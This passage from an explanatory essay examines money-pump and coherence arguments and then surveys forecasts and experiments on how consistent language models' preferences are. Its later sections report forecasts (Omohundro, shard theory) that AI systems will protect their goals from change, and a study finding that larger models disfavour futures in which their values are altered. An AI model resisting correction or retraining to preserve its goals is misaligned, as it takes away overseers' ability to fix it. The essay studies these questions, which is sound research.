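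Someone who thinks rationality concerns only the structure of preferences will reject both limits, but will then find it hard to criticize even circular preferences. Accepting the limits stops us from describing the ticket holder's change of mind as something else, but it doesn't show that the ticket holder is irrational.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that people working on AI safety had been relying on theorems that don't exist. They cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must either behave like an expected utility maximizer or risk ending up with dominated outcomes. But neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's concerns dominated outcomes. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

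The complete class theorem from statistics comes closest to showing that an agent must maximize expected utility. It shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they must be.

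Thornley's main concern is completeness. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* gives the example of someone who cannot compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari. Such a person need not be indifferent between the two. If they were, an extra dollar would settle the choice, but it may make no difference to them. Philosophers call this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

Suppose we give our tickets to an agent with gaps in its preferences, which we'll call the undecided agent. It always holds both of the ticket holder's sets of values, and prefers one result to another only if the first is better by both sets. It has no preference between A and B, even if we add 1 in cash to either, but it prefers A plus 1 to A. Its preferences never change, but they don't fit a single utility function.

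Hammond defines preference so that completeness follows. An agent weakly prefers y to z if choosing y from the two would not be regrettable, and at least one of the options must always meet this condition. By this definition, the undecided agent is indifferent between A and B, and between B and A plus 1. But it prefers A plus 1 to A, which violates transitivity, so the definition shifts the disagreement from completeness to transitivity without settling it.

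### A pump for preferential gaps

Gustafsson offers a money pump against agents with gaps. Suppose the undecided agent holds A and knows that it will receive the following offers, any of which ends the trading if it accepts:

1. Pay 1 and keep A.
2. Pay 2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay 1.

At the last offer, the agent has no preference between A and B less 1, so it might choose either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting B less 1 instead of B, with no chance of anything it prefers to B. Gustafsson argues that taking such a risk is irrational, so the agent accepts the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between A less 2 and B, and again the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks getting A less 2 instead of A less 1, with no chance of anything it prefers to A less 1. So the agent pays 1 at the start, though it could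 have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it turns down B at the third offer, it won't pay 1 for B at the fourth, so refusing the third offer is no longer risky. If it refuses to pay 1 at the start, it won't pay 2 at the next step. It may end up with either ticket, but it never pays.

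The rule also never makes the undecided agent act against its preferences. Suppose it did. The agent has turned down X and can now have Y, which it likes less than X, or Z, which it likes less than Y. The rule would force it to choose Z. But if its preferences are transitive, it also likes Z less than X, so both remaining options are worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would not have turned down X to reach them. A similar argument works for longer sequences if the agent knows what offers are coming and its preferences stay the same.

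Gustafsson argues that an agent with no preference either way does nothing irrational by departing from its plan. He rejects rules of this kind for that reason, as he does the conservative version of resolute choice. In Hammond's terms, the rule violates consistency, because the agent may choose B less 1 if it starts with the fourth offer but not if it has already turned down B. Thornley replies that an agent with gaps in its preferences still has good reason to follow the rule, since doing so prevents losses without going against any preference.

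That reply seems strong enough to show that gaps don't force an agent into dominated outcomes, but it doesn't remove every constraint on the agent. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms rely on completeness. This is true of the arguments for the full versions of those axioms, but not of the argument against circular preferences or the argument for the weakest form of independence.

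In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops a more general rule, partly to help design AI systems that are capable but will still shut down. The rule is meant to produce an agent that no one can force into a certain loss and that never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain. Roughly, the agent compares whole plans, starts one only if it prefers no other plan to it, and later makes only choices that continue a plan of this kind.

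Some critics object that after its first choice, such an agent behaves as though it had complete preferences. That may be true within a single series of choices, but two undecided agents could start in the same position and make different first choices, so nobody could predict which complete ranking each would appear to have.

### Trying the rule on the ticket holder

Thornley's rule is less attractive for an agent whose preferences change. Suppose the ticket holder starts with A, pays 1 to swap it for B while anxious, and then becomes calm. The trader now offers A in exchange for B and another 1. Accepting would leave the holder with A less 2, which is worse than the A it turned down earlier, so the rule forbids the trade and prevents the money pump. But the calm holder must then keep B less 1, which it values at 5, when it could have had A less 2, which it values at 8.

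The proof that the rule never goes against a preference doesn't apply here. When calm, the agent holding B less 1 also ranks it below the A it gave up, so by its calm ranking it should never have made the first trade. It made that trade because it was anxious.

We also have to decide which ranking defines "worse". In the table, we apply three versions of the rule to this round trip and to the earlier case in which a trader charges the calm holder 2 to withdraw tomorrow's offer of B for 1.

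| "Worse" means worse by | Calm holder can swap B back for A | Trader offers to withdraw tomorrow's offer for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its ranking now | Forbids both keeping B and swapping back | Holder pays, because it could still buy B tomorrow |
| Both rankings | Must keep B | Holder pays, for the same reason |
| Its ranking when it turned the option down | Must keep B | Holder refuses, because it will have to keep A tomorrow |

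The third version stops both schemes. In the second scheme, the calm holder turns down A less 2, which it values at 8. Tomorrow it can't take B less 1, because it valued that at only 5 when calm. It has to keep A, although by then it values A at 6 and B less 1 at 9. The rule protects the agent only by making it act on a ranking it no longer has, so the rule needs the same defence as resolute choice.

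Petersen's rule would also protect the holder if, like the undecided agent, the holder preferred one result to another only when both moods agreed. Keeping A and buying B once would both be acceptable plans, but paying 2 to end up with A would not. The holder's mood could decide between the acceptable plans, so an anxious holder could still buy B, but it would then have to keep B even when calm. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore offers a way to replace changing preferences with fixed but incomplete ones, but does not show that changing preferences are safe.

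### A committee of moods

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that a system with an internal state can avoid exploitation without having a single utility function. One such system has several subagents, each with its own utility function and the power to veto any trade. Which trades the system accepts then depends on what it already holds. Financial markets are similar, because a market's apparent overall preferences depend on how past trades have divided the wealth among the traders.

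The undecided agent can work this way, with a calm member and an anxious member. The calm member vetoes swapping A for B, and the anxious member vetoes swapping B for A, even if the swap comes with a bonus of 1. No utility function fits this behaviour, because B plus 1 would have to be no better than A, and A plus 1 no better than B. But a trader can't money-pump the agent, because it never accepts a trade that makes either member worse off.

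But the veto can cost the agent money. Suppose the agent holds A and could swap it for B, then swap B for A plus 1. Both members prefer A plus 1 to A, but the calm member vetoes the first swap. Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that members of such a system would want to make agreements to avoid these losses, and that the agreements would tend to complete the system's preferences.

We can show this with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent will hold A and can swap it for B plus 3. If the coin lands tails, the agent will hold B and can swap it for A plus 3. The table gives the average value of each policy to each member.

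| Policy | Calm member | Anxious member |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 8 | 8 |
| Accept both swaps | 11 | 11 |
| Accept only after heads | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Accept only after tails | 11.5 | 7.5 |

If the members veto each trade that would hurt them, they refuse both swaps. But before the toss, each member would rather accept both. If they agreed to do so, the agent would treat the two tickets as equally good and take the extra cash, as if it were maximizing the average of the two members' utilities.

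Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell considered only agents that apply the veto one trade at a time. An agent that compares whole plans can reject the first policy in the table without completing its preferences, since that policy is worse for both members. The other three policies remain acceptable, and each maximizes some weighted average of the members' values, so there is also some truth in the claim that an undominated agent will look like a utility maximizer. The disagreement is partly about whether a utility function that we can identify only after the agent has picked a plan should count as the agent's own.

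One could also reply on behalf of Wentworth and Lorell that these examples are too small. An agent with gaps in its preferences might have many more reasons to settle them in a world with many more opportunities to trade. That seems plausible, but it depends on which trades are likely.

For the ticket holder, the more important difference is that only one mood controls its choices at a time. It can buy B while anxious even if it would refuse while calm, so neither mood has a veto, and an agreement between the moods would need something to enforce it. An internal state can protect an agent if it records what the agent holds or has agreed to, but it makes the agent easier to exploit if it determines which ranking the agent acts on.

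### When learning changes the agent's mind

Money pumps can also exploit some agents whose preferences look more reasonable than circular ones. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) considers people who care about how good their evidence is. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed and a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. An agent might prefer a bet on heads to a bet on red, and a bet on tails to a bet on black.

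Now suppose the agent will learn whether the results match, meaning that they are either heads and red or tails and black. If they match, bets on heads and red pay off together, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other. The same is true of tails and black. If they don't match, heads pays off with black, and tails with red. In that case, the agent may or may not still prefer heads to red.

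- If it doesn't, its preference for heads over red will disappear whatever it learns.
- If it does, it must also prefer black to tails, so its preference for tails over black will disappear whatever it learns.

Either way, the agent can foresee giving up one of its present preferences. Suppose it will give up its preference for heads over red. Today it holds the heads bet, which it values at $50, and it values the red bet at $40. A trader plans to tell it whether the results match, then offer it the red bet plus $1 in exchange for the heads bet. The agent knows it will accept. Today it would rather pay $5 to cancel the plan, although it could keep the heads bet for free by hearing the news and refusing the swap.

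Earlier arguments against such agents relied on stronger assumptions. Some used a version of Savage's axioms that includes P4, which the life insurance buyer violated, and others assumed that agents trust themselves to choose well after a mistake. Elga and Gustafsson make neither assumption, but they do assume that the agent's preferences are always complete and transitive, and that its preferences over outcomes never change. They also acknowledge that we can't infer irrationality from exploitability without answering the many objections to doing so.

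The last part of their argument, from a foreseen reversal to a money pump, resembles the case of the calm ticket holder who pays to have tomorrow's offer withdrawn. But the part that leads to the reversal doesn't apply to the ticket holder. The bettor's change of mind follows from how it ranks bets today, which gives us a reason to criticize that ranking. Nothing in the ticket holder's calm ranking implies that it will become anxious or that anxiety will make it prefer B.

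An agent that cares only about its state at payoff can also change its mind when it learns something, but not in the way this pump requires. If it now prefers A, learning that it will be anxious at payoff would make it prefer B, but learning that it will be calm would strengthen its preference for A. Because only one of the two answers would change its mind, it has no reason to pay to avoid finding out.

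## What do these arguments predict about AI systems, and what has been measured?

Some AI researchers expect capable AI systems to get rid of inconsistent preferences, because inconsistency wastes resources. Larger language models give more consistent answers about what they prefer, but their rankings still change with the task. Most experiments record separate choices, so we can't tell from them whether a model would lose anything because of these changes.

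### The forecast

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems able to rewrite themselves would come to act on one consistent utility function and would protect it from change. A system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, so it has a reason to remove the inconsistencies. It also has a reason to keep its other goals as they are, because a later version with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing popularized coherence arguments, argued more cautiously that sufficiently optimized systems would at least look coherent to us, because we couldn't find any inconsistencies to exploit.

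Bales (2023) gives a version of this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that doesn't depend on self-modification. Developers work to make systems competent, competition favours the most competent ones, and AI helps with development. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this process should tend to make systems less exploitable.

The ticket holder example shows a difficulty with the forecast. The holder would pay to make its current ranking permanent, whether it was calm or anxious, just as it would pay to guard its current mood. Making either ranking permanent would end the round trips, so the wish to avoid losses doesn't determine which one survives. That may depend on the holder's mood when it first gets the chance to change itself.

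### A pressure toward coherence

Katja Grace makes a weaker claim in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). She argues that incoherence puts some pressure on an agent to reform its preferences, but that this pressure may often be too weak to matter. The agent changes only if it can detect the problem, faces a serious enough risk of loss, sees the loss as a reason to change, and can change its preferences. An agent that loses money through its trades might instead conclude that the loss was fine, since each trade was good at the time.

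Grace expects reformed agents to resemble their old selves but with less conflict. An agent that is indifferent to trading a red ball for anything from 10 to 15 blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about 12, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated new desire. With a similar compromise, the ticket holder would value both tickets at 8. But when calm, the holder would rather make its current values of 10 and 6 permanent, so a compromise seems more likely if neither mood can act alone, or if someone else carries out the reform.

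Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that coherence by itself doesn't imply any particular goals. A robot that only twitches could be maximizing a utility function that ranks its exact history of twitches above everything else. Any behaviour can be explained this way if outcomes are described in enough detail. Grace answers in the AI Impacts article that reform would rarely produce such a robot, because AI systems with preferences will probably start out caring about more ordinary things, such as money or clicks. That seems plausible, but it supports Shah's main point, because the prediction now depends on the system's initial preferences.

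### Is avoiding exploitation worth the cost?

Bales argues that an agent could avoid every guaranteed loss without maximizing expected utility. The clearest example is an agent that violates the continuity axiom by being willing to pay a penny to avoid any risk of some outcome, however small. This may seem unwise, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will lose something and get nothing in return.

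Bales also doubts that complete protection would be worth the effort. An inconsistency does harm only if someone can find it and profit from it, and fraud or force would still work against a perfectly coherent agent. Protection also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into making the system better at, say, understanding financial markets, and calculating expected utilities exactly becomes intractable when the world is described in enough detail.

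An AI system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A faces a further problem when it designs its successor. A coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it will sometimes give up resources to get A instead of C, and the original system would consider that a sacrifice for a worse outcome.

Many successful institutions have exploitable preferences. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are consistent. Democracies change their priorities when a new party takes power, much as the ticket holder does when its mood changes. Bales doesn't treat these examples as decisive, and institutions may be less able to reform themselves than software is. But the examples show that strong competition need not remove every inconsistency.

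Bales makes the more modest prediction that AI systems will tend to approximate expected utility maximizers more closely, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. On this view, a system could handle everyday trades consistently and still have preferences that shift in unusual circumstances.

### Several goals in one system

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, mainly as an account of how people acquire values. They think that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, in situations like the one where it occurred. This produces "shards", each of which influences decisions in certain contexts. A child who has often enjoyed juice may want it badly when a carton is in sight and hardly think about it otherwise. If training shapes AI systems in the same way, they may have several goals that are active in different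 contexts, and no single utility function.

If this is right, how a system changes itself will depend on which goals are active when it considers a change. A goal that is active during planning can lead the system to reject changes that would remove it. The system might give up a goal without resistance if that goal becomes active only when its object is nearby, because the goal may then have no effect on planning. If several goals are active during planning, the system might also settle on a compromise that preserves them all, with each keeping its influence in its own contexts. A ticket holder that did all its planning while calm would probably favour its calm ranking, even if it were anxious half the time.

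Shard theory and Omohundro's argument both imply that AI systems may protect their goals, but shard theory doesn't imply that systems will merge those goals into one. A system could instead protect a set of goals whose influence changes with the context.

### How consistent are language models?

The best-known evidence for the forecast comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, repeated the questions, and fitted a utility function that allows for random variation. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

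P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This function fitted the choices of more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models also valued lotteries at closer to their expected utility.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which their own ranking of two outcomes had reversed. Larger models rated these futures less favourably when the reversal was more severe. This fits Omohundro's prediction that systems will want to protect their goals, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

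A good fit can hide a shifting preference, however. Suppose the ticket holder is calm in three quarters of the trials and always chooses A, but is anxious in the rest and chooses B. The formula would give A the higher average utility and treat the anxious choices as random variation. To detect the effect of mood, we would need to know in which trials the holder was anxious.

One of the study's results may point to choices that change over time. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different amount after 1 to 60 months. As models got larger, hyperbolic discounting fitted their choices better and discounting at a constant rate fitted them worse. Under hyperbolic discounting, a payment of x after n months is worth x / (1 + kn), where a higher k means more impatience. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this pattern as giving considerable weight to the distant future, but hyperbolic discounting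 also makes people abandon plans, like the impatient agent that planned to wait for 15 and then took the 10. Because every choice included an immediate payment, the experiment can't show whether a model's choice would change as the date approached.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 compare cards from the game Dominion. GPT-4's preferences contained far fewer cycles. When the researchers showed a model one of its cycles and asked whether it wanted to remove it, GPT-4 always said yes, under all six versions of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not always do so. Coherence arguments predict this kind of reform, but the models only stated what they would do. Cards are also a means to winning, so a cycle among them is more clearly a mistake than a conflict between two things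 the model values for their own sake would be.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models on investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models always preferred an investment that was better on both measures (dominance). Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1, a perfect score. But adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of them over the other, much as decoys did in the starling experiments. On an index where 1 means no such effect, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. The order of their preferences was more stable than the strength, so the effect mostly matters when two options are close in value.

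Some researchers doubt that these answers reveal much about what a model will do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues studied stated preferences, and cites later research that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. It also reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to motivate better work, with no reliable effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites a study in which measured preferences matched models' refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly.

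### Noise, wording and context

If a model chooses A one day and B the next, its preference may not have shifted. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so identical questions can get different answers. A model may also react to irrelevant details of wording or order. When offered two identical investments, many of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested still strongly favoured the one in a particular position. If a preference does shift with a model's condition, the change should recur whenever the model is in that condition, even if the question is reworded.

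*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) looked for changes like this by placing the same choices inside different tasks. Five models made over 1.2 million choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task specified. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including "better vibes" and higher life expectancy, with 20 repetitions in each context. For Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers also varied the wording and the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output.

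| What changed for Llama-3.3-70B | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Task | 22 of 60 (37%) |

About 5% of comparisons would differ by chance at the usual threshold for significance, so changing the temperature seems to have made no real difference to the ranking. The task had a much larger effect, and its direction was consistent across models. All five moved towards countries in the Global South when writing a video blog script and towards the Global North with no task.

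In a second experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money and changes to AI systems. Their overall rankings were similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Taking the highest and lowest of five estimates exaggerates the variation, but the rates in two contexts still typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

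When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog task and for none in the other contexts, so even a preference about AI self-modification can depend on the task. Of the five models, Claude was the most sensitive to context and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results suggest that a model can be more consistent within one context and still vary more between contexts.

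This is the closest of these results to a shifting preference, but Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead have inferred that its user expected a different answer. A model writing for Reddit may choose what suits a Reddit post. In that case, the value of an answer depends on where it will appear, much as the value of soup depends on whether the person eating it is cold.

We could distinguish between the explanations by asking a model to choose something for a news article while it is writing a Reddit post, and again while it is writing the article. If only the destination matters, the answers should match. If they differ, the model's ranking depends on what it is doing when it chooses, which would be more like the way present hunger affects which snack a person chooses for next week.

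Earlier studies cited by Trhlik and colleagues found that telling a model to play a character also changes the values it expresses. This is weaker evidence of a shifting preference, because the model is told to take someone else's point of view.

### Emotional prompts and internal representations

Prompts meant to induce emotions have had weaker effects than the task did. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine an emotional scene and then play the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player makes 100 choices among four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 each time but lose money in the long run because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 and are better overall.

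The study focused on anger and four fairly small models, including GPT-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B, with 18 runs per configuration. On average, induced emotion had no significant effect. Anger made some combinations of model and agent design less sensitive to penalties, and it sometimes led them to settle on a few decks too early. These effects need replication because they appeared only in some settings. They may also reflect a change in how the models learned from the game rather than in what they preferred.

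An emotional prompt changes the text a model reads, so it is hard to tell whether the model has entered a different state or is just continuing the text. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly, a method called steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering representations of emotion changed behaviour in models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. It also describes Anthropic research that identified 171 such representations in a larger model and found that they affect its behaviour. A model's text could seem calm while its representation of desperation was highly active.

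These representations resemble moods in that they are internal conditions that affect the model's behaviour and may not be obvious from its words. But a change in behaviour or tone isn't necessarily a change in preference. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), for example, used steering to rewrite texts with a different emotion. To show a shifting preference, researchers would have to steer a model towards calm and then towards anxiety, offer it the same fully described outcomes each time, and find that its ranking reliably reversed.

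### Can anyone pump a language model?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models are exploitable because they choose each word by how likely it is to come next. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 40% when asked whether A is true, 40% for B, and 80% for "A or B". If it always gives the more likely answer, it will answer no to A and no to B but yes to "A or B". Goldstein makes a related argument that a model's choices between actions must contain cycles, which a trader could exploit. He suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system.

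The argument assumes that the model's word probabilities reflect the meanings of sentences and leave some uncertainty about which actions are preferable. It also works best when the questions come in separate conversations, because within one conversation the model can read its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the underlying model from an agent that might exist only for the length of a conversation. If the agents in several conversations can spend from the same account, they resemble the married couple whom a trader could money-pump even though neither spouse had circular preferences.

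Even if preference cycles must exist somewhere, a trader has to find them, and they were rare in the large models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. Changes between contexts might be easier to exploit. Suppose a model values an asset at $155 during one task and $100 during another. A trader could sell it the asset for $150 during the first task and buy it back for $105 during the second, and the model would lose $45. For this to work, the model would have to trade at the values it states and keep its holdings between tasks.

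*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offers a design that could be adapted for such a test. Its prompts describe two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. Some prompts describe people as preferring Tenits, for example 26 Tenits over 28 Tanas, and others describe the reverse. The models then choose between a lottery that pays 10 units in one currency or the other and a safe payment of 10, 8 or 5 units. A model that takes 5 units of its favoured currency gives up half the lottery's expected payment.

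Experimenters could turn this into a series of trades. A model that followed the first prompt would exchange 28 Tanas for 26 Tenits. If the reversed prompt then led it to accept 11 Tanas for 12 Tenits, it could trade twice and end up with 22 Tanas and 2 Tenits, 4 fewer units than it started with. The experimenters would also need to run the trades without changing the prompt for comparison, because a model that chooses partly at random can lose money too.

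None of the experiments described here shows a model losing resources in this way. Mazeika and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster, and Trhlik and colleagues collected separate choices, and no holdings carried over from one choice to the next. The balance did carry over in the gambling task, but a model that ignored penalties would lose by choosing bad decks, not by paying to reverse its own trades.
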